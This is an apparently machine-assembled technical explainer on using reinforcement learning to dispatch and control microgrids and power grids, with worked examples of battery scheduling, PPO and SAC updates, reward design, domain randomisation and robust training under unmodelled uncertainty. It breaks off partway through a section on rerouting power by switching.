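# Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids and Microgrids: Assuring Safety When the Model Is Wrong

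## How microgrids and power grids are controlled

A microgrid is a local electricity network with its own generation, storage and loads that one control system operates as a unit. Some connect to a larger grid and can separate from it if it fails. Others always run islanded, without a connection to a larger grid, usually because the nearest transmission line is too far away. Researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better decisions by trial and error, to run both microgrids and the large grids that serve whole countries. Whether operators can trust such controllers depends on how electricity networks behave when something goes wrong and how well anyone can model that behaviour in advance.

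### A village with a wind turbine, two generators and a battery

About 75% of Canada's remote communities get their electricity from diesel generators, according to *AutoGrid AI* (2025). Utilities are adding wind turbines to burn less fuel, but the turbines make the supply harder to manage. Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) simulated such a village in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, using a year of data from real remote microgrids. The village has one wind turbine, two fuel-burning generators and a battery. Demand ranges from 180 to 540 kW and averages 320 kW, while available wind power ranges from 0 to 400 kW and averages 272 kW. At each step, a controller decides how much power each machine supplies, which engineers call dispatch.

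On those averages, wind nearly meets the village's demand, but it falls short on calm evenings, and the generators and battery have operating limits. Each generator can supply 400 kW, or 440 kW in an emergency. It needs a three-minute warm-up, must then run for at least 30 minutes, and delivers nothing during a five-minute cool-down. It burns 10 litres of fuel for each hour it runs, plus 0.25 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates, so it uses more fuel per kilowatt-hour when lightly loaded. The battery holds 672 kWh. Its state of charge, the energy stored as a share of capacity, must stay between 10% and 90% in normal use but can fall to 5% in an emergency.

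Suppose the wind drops to zero while demand peaks at 540 kW, the battery is at 10%, and the second generator has just begun to cool down. The first generator supplies its emergency maximum of 440 kW, and the battery must supply the other 100 kW. The emergency reserve lasts about 19 minutes, which is enough because the second generator is running again after eight. But if the battery's gauge reads four percentage points too high, the reserve lasts less than four minutes, and the battery reaches its limit before the second generator delivers any power.

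Real villages have much the same equipment. *Community-Centric Multi-Criteria Assessment Framework for Energy Transition* (2025) describes the Shungnak-Kobuk microgrid in Alaska, which has 1,373 kW of diesel generation, 224 kW of solar panels and a 384 kWh battery. On a typical winter day in 2023, the battery was not used and the diesel generators supplied the whole load. On a typical summer day, the diesel generators were off for a total of 100 minutes, while the solar panels and battery supplied all the power.

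### What happens when supply and demand differ

The wires of a network store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every instant. In an alternating-current network a mismatch shows up as a change in frequency. The generators turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. When the load takes more power than the engines deliver, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning rotors, and they slow down. The swing equation gives the rate:

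$$\frac{2H}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{P_m-P_e}{S}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $P_m$ is the mechanical power from the engines, $P_e$ is the electrical power the load draws, and $S$ is the rating of the machines. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply power at that rating.

In a small system $H$ and $S$ are both small. Shah, Shirazi and colleagues (*High-Fidelity Model of Stand-Alone Diesel Electric Generator with Hybrid Turbine-Governor Configuration*, 2022) raised the load on a 400 kVA diesel generator, like those in remote microgrids, from 80 to 240 kW in one step and fitted a model to the recorded response. The fitted inertia constant was 0.736 seconds. With that value in the swing equation, the frequency starts to fall at about 16 Hz per second. The governor, which regulates the engine's fuel, soon stops the fall, and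 in the test the generator settled after about four seconds. For comparison, most of the United States begins to disconnect customers automatically at 59.5 Hz (IEEE Electrification, 2022). Frequency falls much more slowly in large grids because they have much more spinning mass.

A microgrid that suddenly loses its link to the main grid experiences a similar shock. *Distributionally Robust Frequency-Constrained Microgrid Scheduling Towards Seamless Islanding* (2024) explains that the microgrid's frequency falls if it was importing power and rises if it was exporting. Operators commonly respond to a fall by cutting off non-essential loads, which takes a moment. *Scheduling of Software-Defined Microgrids for Optimal Frequency Regulation* (2022) warns that a planner who leaves this delay out of the model overestimates how much the cuts help and schedules too little reserve.

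Controllers must also hold voltage steady. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, so the voltage rises if that equipment disconnects. Continental Spain and Portugal lost their electricity this way on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first overvoltage blackout of its kind. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, about 2,000 MW of generation in Spain disconnected in three steps. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, the voltage rose further, and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic load shedding operated, but it is a remedy for low frequency, and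 disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

Voltage and frequency depend on each other more in a small network than in a large one. Farrokhabadi, Cañizares and colleagues, summarising an engineering task force's work on microgrid stability, list this dependence among the features that set microgrids apart, along with low inertia and intermittent generation.

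### Three levels of control

Engineers divide this work among controllers that act at different speeds, and *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) gives the usual time scales. Primary control acts within milliseconds to seconds and keeps voltage and frequency stable. Secondary control takes seconds to minutes and returns both to their normal values. Tertiary control takes minutes to hours and deals with cost, including dispatch. The boundaries between these levels are loose, and *Peer-to-Peer Control of Microgrids* (2017) describes secondary control that acts about every 15 minutes. Large transmission grids use the same hierarchy.

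Primary control commonly relies on droop, a rule that each generator or battery inverter can follow using only its own measurements:

$$f = f_0 - m\,(P-P_0)$$

Under droop control, a unit that supplies more power $P$ than its set value $P_0$ lowers its frequency $f$ in proportion to the excess, with slope $m$. All units on the network share one frequency, so they settle at outputs that split the load in a planned ratio without communicating. Primary control can therefore keep a microgrid stable even when the data network fails. Because droop responds only in proportion to the deviation, the frequency settles slightly below normal after a load increase.

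Removing that error requires an integral term. A proportional-integral controller adds a correction proportional to the present error to one proportional to the error accumulated over time, and the accumulated part keeps changing until the error is zero. Secondary control usually works this way, but it has to be slower than primary control. *Breaking the Hierarchy* (2014) notes that the two loops can disturb each other unless engineers separate their time scales, tune them carefully or know the load.

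Most proposals for learned control of microgrids concern the tertiary level, and their simulators often do not model frequency at all. Nekoei and colleagues simulate a village in one-minute steps and require generation to equal demand at each step. Halev, Liu and Liu, in *Microgrid Control Under Uncertainty*, use one-hour steps. Such simulators assume that the faster control levels work within each step. This is a reasonable division of labour, but a dispatcher can make the assumption false in a real microgrid. If the battery holds the frequency while the engines are off, a dispatcher that empties the battery to save fuel also uses up the fast reserve.

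### Rules and model predictive control

Most dispatchers in use today follow rule-based control, which means fixed if-then rules written by engineers. The simplest rules use only current conditions. Those in *Lifelong Control of Off-grid Microgrid with Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtract demand from renewable output and divide the surplus or shortfall between the battery and the generator. Nekoei and colleagues reproduce a more detailed set of rules already used in industry. These rules keep one generator on at all times. They start the second when the first has run above 90% of its available power for five minutes, or immediately if it exceeds 100%, and stop the second once a single generator could carry the load at 70% for five minutes. The battery charges only from surplus wind until it reaches 90%, then discharges at full power down to 10%, then switches back to charging.

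Engineers can read such rules, debate them and predict how they will behave in difficult conditions. But the rules use more fuel than necessary because they don't account for tomorrow's wind. Halev and colleagues add that the number of rules grows with the number of situations and possible actions, until writing a suitable set becomes cumbersome or even impossible.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the rules with a calculation. At each step the controller takes the current state $x_0$ and a forecast $\hat w$ of demand and wind over a horizon of $N$ steps, and solves

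$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,\hat w_k)$$

together with all the limits on the equipment. The cost $c$ might be fuel plus battery wear. The model $f$ includes equations like the one Halev and colleagues use for a battery, $B_{t+1}=B_t+\eta\,b^{+}_t-b^{-}_t/\eta$, where $B$ is the stored energy, $b^{+}$ and $b^{-}$ are the amounts charged and discharged, and $\eta$ is the efficiency. The controller applies only the first action, $u_0$, then measures again and solves the whole problem afresh. The repetition matters, since a forecast that was wrong at noon gets a correction at a quarter past.

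MPC handles constraints explicitly, and with a long enough horizon and perfect knowledge of the future it gives the best result any dispatcher could reach, so researchers use it as a benchmark. Its weaknesses are its reliance on a model and the computation it requires. Generators are either on or off, and batteries either charge or discharge, so the problem mixes whole-number choices with continuous ones. Two generators over 30 steps allow $2^{60}$ on-off patterns, about a billion billion, before any restriction rules some out. Good solvers avoid checking them all, but *An Efficient Method for the Optimal Control of Microgrids Under Uncertainties* (Scaccia, Kerrigan and Sadowska, 2026) still describes approximate solution as the common practice when the problem includes uncertainty.

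### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation to before the controller goes into service. At each step a program receives a description of the system, the state, and picks an action. A number, the reward, then scores the result, and the system moves to its next state. The function that turns states into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards,

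$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. In the village of Nekoei and colleagues the state consists of readings from the machines plus forecasts of wind and demand for the next 7.5 hours. The action is a command to start a generator, stop one or do neither, together with a power setting for the battery. The reward is minus the litres of fuel burned, minus a weighted measure of battery wear.

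*Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, a 2022 review by Chen, Qu and colleagues, points out that utilities generally do not allow a half-trained policy on a live grid. Training by trial and error therefore takes place mostly in a simulator, a program that computes how the microgrid would respond to each action, though some methods can learn from the logs of existing controllers instead. The literature often calls these reinforcement learning methods "model-free" because the learning algorithm does not estimate the equations of the grid. The label can mislead, because a policy trained in a simulator has learned about the simulator's battery and weather. It depends on a model about as much as MPC does, though less visibly.

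Reinforcement learning is still attractive for this work. Chen and colleagues note that power systems are becoming more complex, uncertain and volatile, and that accurate models of them are difficult to obtain. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) lists what one community's controller may have to coordinate in near real time: solar panels, wind, batteries, hydrogen production and storage, fuel cells, trade with the main grid and uncertain household demand. A policy can train on thousands of random combinations of wind and load, without anyone writing a rule for each. Once trained, it also chooses actions quickly, because it evaluates a function instead of solving an optimisation problem. In Nekoei and colleagues' system, one full control step, including simulated look-ahead checks on the action, takes less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary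 processor.

Reinforcement learning has uses beyond dispatch. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, surveys applications from frequency regulation to demand management and stresses that their safety requirements differ. The grid often has minutes to recover from a poor dispatch decision, but may have less than a second after a poor frequency response.

### Unmodelled uncertainty

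Every controller described so far faces uncertainty, much of it harmless because someone has measured it. The dangerous part is unmodelled uncertainty, which is a difference between the real system and the model that neither the model nor its stated error ranges represent. Suppose the model is $x_{t+1}=f_\theta(x_t,u_t,w_t)$, where the disturbance $w$ follows a stated probability distribution and the parameters $\theta$ lie in a stated range $\Theta$. Uncertainty is unmodelled when no combination of a $\theta$ in $\Theta$ and a disturbance from the stated distribution makes the equation behave as the real equipment does.

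The village battery illustrates the distinction. In the first case, the distribution of the forecast error is known. Suppose records show that hourly wind forecasts are typically off by 30 kW, with errors independent from hour to hour. Over four hours of charging, the energy reaching the battery is then uncertain by about 60 kWh, or 9% of its capacity, and a controller can hold back a reserve sized to that uncertainty.

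A known parameter range is a different kind of uncertainty, because more weather data would not narrow it. For example, a manufacturer may state that a storage unit returns between 90% and 95% of the energy put into it, without giving the exact figure for that unit. The controller can plan for 90% and lose a little money if the actual figure is higher.

As an example of unmodelled uncertainty, suppose one weak cell's voltage sags on very cold nights, and the battery's protection then disconnects the whole unit at a state of charge of 18%. The model leaves out temperature and individual cells, and sets the minimum state of charge at 10%. Varying the efficiency between 90% and 95%, or simulating a run of bad wind forecasts, cannot reproduce a sudden drop from 600 kW of available power to zero. Reserves sized for the other two kinds of uncertainty may well be held in the battery that has just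 disconnected.

Whether an effect counts as unmodelled depends on the model, and engineers can model more effects as they learn more. Halev and colleagues test controllers on a battery whose true efficiency decays while the controller's model keeps it constant, so the decay is unmodelled. Once an engineer adds a range of decay rates to the model, the same decay becomes parameter uncertainty.

Other fields have their own names for nearly the same idea. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) lists "deep", "severe", "Knightian" and "radical" uncertainty. The last two terms go back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) describes an unknown unknown in programming terms, as an event that nobody expected and no software handles. In practice, a simulator can rank options wrongly without any warning.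 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of choosing between steel and concrete for a record-breaking bridge when the simulation favours steel but is known to be worse at modelling it. Someone who suspects hidden errors might sensibly choose concrete. A utility faces the same choice when a dispatcher saves fuel by running the battery close to empty, where battery models may be least accurate.

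Model errors can also affect large grids. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the operators' calculations had classed the system as secure against the loss of any single element, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. A chain of losses followed. ENTSO-E's panel found that many generators had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A calculation that assumes the specified settings would show such generators staying connected longer than they really do. The panel's account involves no learned controller. EPRI, an electricity research institute, concluded more generally that planning by simulation depends on accurate models and timely reassessment.

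### Why a good average is not assurance

Assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers set out the reasons and evidence in a structured argument, called an assurance case, that others can challenge. A low average cost is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one dispatcher costs 1,000 dollars every day. Another costs 900 dollars but blacks out the village on one day in a thousand, and the planners price that blackout at 50,000 dollars. The second averages 950 dollars a day, so it ranks higher. That ranking depends on the price of a blackout and on how often blackouts happen, which hardly anyone has the data to estimate. In a 100-day test, the second dispatcher has about a 90% chance of causing no blackouts.

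In the village simulation, one of the comparison controllers always tries to stop the generators and run on wind and battery power. Without the look-ahead check on its actions, it burned hardly any fuel, so a comparison based on fuel alone would have favored it. But it repeatedly caused lost load, meaning demand that the system could not serve.

Nekoei and colleagues tested a safety layer, which replaces unsafe actions with permitted ones, and found no constraint violations in 100 test days. These were the first ten days of each month from February to November, so December and January were not tested. The layer's checks also simulate a worst case in which demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record. But the paper guarantees safety only "assuming accurate digital twins". A digital twin is a simulation of particular equipment, kept up to date with data from the equipment's sensors.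 In the experiment, the twin's readings matched the simulated battery exactly.

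## Training a controller in a simulated microgrid

Henri, Levent and colleagues (2020) released *pymgrid*, an open simulator for training and testing microgrid controllers. Avishai Halev, one of its authors, now maintains an extended version called python-microgrid. It simulates tertiary control in one-hour steps, so a year takes 8,760 steps.

The load and solar data come from five US cities in different climate zones. Each series covers a "typical meteorological year", a standard weather record meant to represent usual rather than extreme conditions. To build a microgrid, the program draws a peak load at random, scales a load profile to match and sizes the equipment around it. The battery can deliver three to five hours of average load. Every simulated microgrid has at least one source that can carry the whole load, because any main-grid connection exceeds the peak load and any diesel generator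 can cover it.

Halev and colleagues trained policies on the first eight months of a year, in 30-day episodes that started at random hours, and tested them on the last four months.

### State, action, battery and cost

Each simulated hour begins with the state:

$$s_t=(NL_t,\ SOC_t,\ p_t,\ p_{t+1},\dots,p_{t+H-1})$$

$NL$ is the net load (demand minus solar output), $SOC$ is the battery's state of charge, and $p_t$ is the current price of electricity from the main grid. The other prices are forecasts. With $H=24$, the policy receives the current price and the next 23.

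A policy can respond only to what the state contains. When Halev and colleagues left out all price information, the policy behaved almost exactly like rule-based control, because nothing in the state indicated when stored energy would be worth more. Their state also omits the battery's temperature. The state in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) includes it, along with the time of day and the time of year.

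The policy then picks an action: how much to charge or discharge the battery ($b_t$), how much energy to buy from the main grid ($D_t$), how much the generator should produce ($G_t$), and whether to switch the generator on or off. The simulator carries out these commands and uses as much solar power as needed to balance supply and demand. Unused solar power costs nothing. Any remaining shortfall becomes lost load, and any surplus counts as excess generation.

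Next the simulator updates the battery with the equation already given for MPC, writing $c$ for the energy sent to the battery and $d$ for the energy it delivers:

$$B_{t+1}=B_t+\eta c-\frac{d}{\eta}$$

With an efficiency $\eta$ of 0.9, charging the battery with 100 kWh stores 90 kWh, and discharging those 90 kWh delivers 81 kWh. The equation uses the same efficiency in every season and at every power level. The battery also has fixed limits: python-microgrid users set its minimum and maximum capacity and its maximum charge and discharge per step.

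Finally the simulator adds up the cost of the hour:

$$C_t=c_B|b_t|+p_tD_t^{+}+c_GG_t+c_{LL}LL_t+c_OO_t$$

The terms of the cost $C_t$ are battery use, grid imports, generator output, lost load and excess generation, and the reward is $-C_t$. By default, python-microgrid's *pymgrid.Microgrid* class charges 10 for each unit of lost load and 2 for each unit of excess generation. The generator's cost is proportional to its output, so the formula leaves out fuel like the 10 litres an hour that the village generators burn just by running. The reward therefore doesn't discourage a policy from running a generator lightly loaded.

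This formula simplifies battery wear to a flat charge per kilowatt-hour. Salaorni and colleagues instead simulate ageing and charge the policy for the share of the battery's life that each action uses up. If a battery costs 100,000 dollars and reaches the end of its life when its capacity has fallen to 80%, an action that reduces capacity by 0.01 percentage points uses one two-thousandth of its life and costs 50 dollars.

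### One hour by hand

An example microgrid has a main-grid connection, a battery and no generator. The battery has a capacity of 400 kWh and must not fall below 10%, or 40 kWh. It is now 40% charged, so it stores 160 kWh and can release 120 kWh, of which 108 kWh remain after losses. The net load is 100 kWh in this hour and 100 kWh in the next. Grid electricity costs $0.10 per kWh in this hour and $0.30 in the next, and battery use costs $0.02 per kWh.

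The policy might discharge the battery now, or buy from the grid now and save the battery for the expensive hour.

| | Discharge now | Buy now |
|---|---|---|
| Battery delivers, this hour | 100 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Grid supplies, this hour | 0 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Cost, this hour | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Energy left in the battery | 48.9 kWh | 160 kWh |
| Battery delivers, next hour | 8 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Grid supplies, next hour | 92 kWh | 0 kWh |
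| Cost, next hour | $27.76 | $2.00 |
| Cost of both hours | $29.76 | $12.00 |

Discharging is 8 dollars better after one hour but 17.76 dollars worse after two. A learner that maximized only the immediate reward would choose wrongly every time. Reinforcement learning algorithms avoid this mistake by also learning a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state.

Suppose an untrained policy picks each option half the time, so its average total over the two hours is −$20.88. Buying now gives a total $8.88 above that average, and discharging now gives one $8.88 below it. This difference between an action's result and the policy's average is called the action's advantage. From many such hours, the policy learns to save its stored energy when the forecast shows a price rise and the battery has only about one hour's supply left.

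### How PPO and SAC improve the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, in limited steps. It runs the current policy for a stretch of simulated hours, estimates the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each action taken, and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise

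$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares how likely the new policy is to take the action with how likely the old one was. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, making "buy now" more likely raises the objective until its probability has gone from 50% to 60%. Beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this batch of data. "Discharge now" falls to 40% in the same way. The algorithm then throws the batch away, collects new data with the updated policy and repeats. (A real battery command is a continuous quantity, so in practice the policy shifts the centre and width of a bell curve of possible commands.)

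The limit exists because the advantages describe the old policy, so a large step relies on estimates for situations that policy seldom reached. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while the version with no limit scored −0.39.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is more economical with data, because it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

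$$\max_\pi\ \sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big]$$

$\mathcal H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus, which keeps the policy trying alternatives. For each state, SAC moves the policy towards action probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the estimated total reward of an action.

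In the hour worked above, the two $Q$ values differ by 17.76, so with $\alpha=10$ the policy would buy now about 86% of the time. If the rewards were in cents, the difference would be 1,776 and the policy would practically always buy now, with no exploration left. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to the scale of the rewards, and their 2018 version adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the entropy near a target.

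Training on one year of data can repeat the same weather many times. The policy in *AutoGrid AI* trained for 100,000 hourly steps on data from 2021, equivalent to more than eleven passes through that year.

### When the lost-load penalty hides the savings

The comparison above assumed that supply matched demand exactly. In the original action space, a new policy has to learn to choose several numbers that together make supply match demand. Suppose it leaves the battery idle and buys 98 kWh for a net load of 100 kWh. At the default price, the missing 2 kWh cost 20 dollars, more than the 17.76 dollars that separate good battery scheduling from bad. Early in training the shortfalls are far larger, and the advantage of almost every action reflects the size of the imbalance it caused. Halev and colleagues found that policies trained this way never became cost-competitive.

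If the penalty for lost load were lowered to 0.05 dollars per kWh while grid power cost 0.30, the cheapest course would be to leave customers without power. Designers therefore keep the penalty high and tune the other terms around it, as *AutoGrid AI* did by hand. An alternative is constrained training, which automatically adjusts the penalty to keep average lost load under a limit.

Halev and colleagues changed the action space instead. The policy first chooses its actions as fractions of the net load, so $a=1$ for the battery means that the battery covers all of it. Then one component, either the grid or the generator, becomes the "slack" and absorbs the remainder:

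$$\text{slack energy}=NL_t\Big(1-\sum_i a_i\Big)$$

With the battery at 0.7, the grid automatically supplies the other 30% of the net load. Every action now balances supply and demand, so lost load and excess generation are always zero and the controller only has to learn the economics. This makes the battery slightly less flexible. Its command can't exceed the net load, so it can barely charge from the grid in an hour when solar output and demand are almost equal.

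They also shifted the reward, adding back what the hour would have cost with the slack component alone:

$$r'_t=r_t+p_{\text{slack}}\max(NL_t,0)$$

In the worked example, discharging now earns $-2+10=8$ dollars in the first hour and 2.24 in the second, for a total of 10.24. Buying now earns 0 and then 28, for a total of 28. The gap is still 17.76 because the added amount does not depend on what the battery does. Adding it makes the reward easier to learn from without changing which action is best. Yao, Zhao and Forshaw (2025), in *A New Error Temporal Difference Algorithm for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar reward, equal to the savings compared with an idle battery.

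With these changes, PPO in the slack formulation came within about 1% of the cost of MPC with perfect forecasts on Halev and colleagues' main test case. But the formulation also removes scarcity from training. If the main grid failed, the battery could carry the 100 kW load for about five minutes after "discharge now" and for 65 minutes after "buy now". The cost formula ignores this difference, and training with slack never includes an hour in which it matters. This may be acceptable for a microgrid on a reliable grid. In an islanded village, the slack would be a diesel generator that always starts in training.

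PowerZoo, another simulator, takes the opposite approach in its islanded microgrid, which supplies a data centre from solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The microgrid has no slack component, and any power deficit counts as a separate cost that training has to keep within limits. Salaorni and colleagues use a penalty for a narrower purpose. Their simulator trims any battery command that exceeds the physical limits, and the policy loses reward for issuing it.

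Even a well-designed reward can produce uneven results. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) used a similar microgrid task as a benchmark. PPO earned more than the fixed rules on average over 28 test episodes, but its results varied widely between episodes.

### Randomising the simulator

So far the policy has trained on one version of the microgrid, which differs from the real one in ways that nobody fully knows. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the resulting "sim-to-real gap" as the policy's score in the simulator minus its score in reality, on the same measure. The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many randomly varied versions of the simulator. If $\xi$ stands for the varied quantities and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for

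$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

where $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the expected sum of rewards in version $\xi$. At the start of each episode the program draws a new $\xi$, and the rest of the loop stays as before.

The method assumes that the real system is one of the versions in the range, or close to one. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) requires the real parameters to fall within the range. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also allows systems near the range, but gives no guarantee for arbitrary conditions.

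Randomising a simulator's parameters during training can help a great deal when the parameters the controller later meets stay within the randomised range. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor drone learned to balance an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and the other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter policy averaged a reward of 440 and the randomised one 643, although the randomised policy had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428. The test varied the same parameters as training, so it does not show how either policy would cope with other changes, such as a bent propeller.

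Widening the range covers larger errors, but it makes the learning problem harder and may make the policy more cautious, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Da and colleagues add that heavy randomisation can make training unstable, and that some researchers counter this by widening the range gradually as the policy improves. The robotics text recommends measuring the important quantities first, randomising only what remains uncertain, and testing on settings held back from training.

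The more serious limit concerns quantities that nobody thought to vary. Halev and colleagues randomise by adding noise to the load, solar and price series at the start of each episode. The battery equation stays the same throughout. With $w$ for the noisy series and $\eta_0$ for the simulator's efficiency, their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[J(\pi;\eta_0,w)\big]$$

This expression does not include results for any other efficiency or kind of battery, so two policies can score the same on it and differ by any amount on a battery with a different $\eta$.

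Suppose, for example, that the 400 kWh battery has to carry an islanded community through an evening when demand averages 100 kWh, with a standard deviation of 10 kWh. A policy trained with random loads has learned to start the evening with 190 kWh stored. Discharging to the 10% limit delivers 135 kWh, which is 3.5 standard deviations above average demand. In the simulator, the community would run short on about one evening in 4,300.

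Suppose the real battery, like the one described earlier with a weak cell, disconnects at 18% charge on cold nights. It then delivers only 106 kWh, and the community runs short on more than one cold evening in four. Training on a million more random evenings would not make these shortages less frequent. Training with larger load swings would make the policy keep more in reserve, and some of that reserve would cover the battery's fault, but its size would not be based on the fault. Adding noise to the prices would not help.

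Randomising the disconnection point would solve this particular problem, but someone has to suspect it first. The theory has the same limit. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves guarantees for linear systems when the uncertainty comes from fitting a model to limited data, but leaves the case where the model has the wrong form to future work.

The learning rule can also account for forecast errors directly. Yao and colleagues measure how far off their predictions are and discount future rewards more heavily when the error is larger. With a forecast error of 10%, the hourly discount factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.94, so a saving ten hours away counts for 54% of its value instead of 90%. This assumes that past errors are a good guide to future ones. The method was designed for a grid-connected microgrid, and in an islanded one it would have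 the drawback of also shrinking the penalty for lost load the next morning.

### Training against the worst case

An average over many simulators can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a small evening reserve saves one dollar a day compared with a large one. In one simulator out of 1,000, the battery disconnects early and the small reserve leaves 20 kWh unserved, which costs 200 dollars. Averaged over all the simulators, that loss is 20 cents, less than the dollar saved, so the small reserve has the lower average cost under domain randomisation.

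Robust training replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ J(\pi;\xi)$$

$\Xi$ is the set of simulators considered possible, with no probabilities attached. The large reserve is now the better choice because 200 dollars is more than one dollar, and the rarity of the fault no longer matters.

Power engineers already use this idea without reinforcement learning. *An End-to-End Approach for Microgrid Probabilistic Forecasting and Robust Operation* (2025) alternates between two calculations. The first finds the cheapest schedule for all the bad scenarios found so far. The second searches the permitted range of wind, solar and demand for the scenario that makes this schedule most expensive, and adds it to the list. The procedure stops when the two calculations give nearly the same cost. In reinforcement learning, the search for the worst scenario is harder because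 testing each candidate requires running the policy through a simulation. Researchers often train a second policy as an adversary that picks the disturbances, but a weak adversary may miss the worst one.

Robust training needs no estimate of how likely each fault is, so it is useful when no such data exist. It still assumes that the real system belongs to $\Xi$. If the set varies only the battery's efficiency, training does not prepare the policy for a battery that disconnects early. A very large set makes the policy too cautious. If it includes a battery that is dead all winter, the policy will plan for a dead battery every day and keep the generators running.

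### Learning after deployment

Randomised and robust training both finish before the controller goes into service. A third approach lets the policy keep learning from the real microgrid, with its actual battery instead of a simulated one. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that conditions keep changing after deployment, so training a policy and then freezing it only postpones the problem.

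In *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026), a baseline forecaster's error rose from 0.041 in its initial phase to 0.142 in the test phase, which the paper attributes to gradual drift in the relationship between the weather inputs and the power produced. Errors in such forecasts carry over to a policy that relies on them.

A model updated only on recent data can forget what it learned earlier, which is a problem in renewable energy because the earlier patterns return every year. *FreeGNN* (2026) describes this risk for forecasting models and counters it by mixing a small memory of past data into each update. A dispatch policy that adjusts to long sunny days over the summer could likewise forget how to handle winter conditions by November.

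The approach also assumes that the reward can still be measured in service, a condition that *Position* states explicitly. Fuel and grid purchases are easy to meter. Lost load is harder to measure because a meter without power records no demand, and battery wear shows up only over months.

Most importantly for safety, the policy learns about a fault by encountering it. If a battery disconnects at 18% charge only on the coldest nights, the policy sees no sign of this all summer and first learns of it from a blackout. PPO and SAC also explore by sometimes trying actions that look inferior, which on a live system uses real fuel and reserves. Each update also changes the policy that engineers tested, so they must either test it again or limit how much each update can change it.

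## Learned controllers for larger power grids

A microgrid dispatcher decides how much a few machines should produce, but the operator of a large grid must also watch where the power flows. Power spreads over all the lines between producers and consumers according to the lines' electrical properties, and a line that carries too much heats up and sags. If it disconnects, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload as well.

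Researchers have proposed learned controllers for three tasks on larger grids: rerouting power by switching substation connections, controlling voltage, and emergency load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. An operator has minutes to decide on switching, but load shedding has to happen within about a second, too fast for a person to check the controller's choice.

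### Rerouting power by switching

Suppose 300 MW flows from a windy region to a city over two routes. Power divides between parallel routes in inverse proportion to their reactance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. With reactances of 10 and 20 ohms, the first route carries 200 MW and the second 100 MW. If the first route's limit is 180 MW and the second's is 150 MW, the first is overloaded by 11%.

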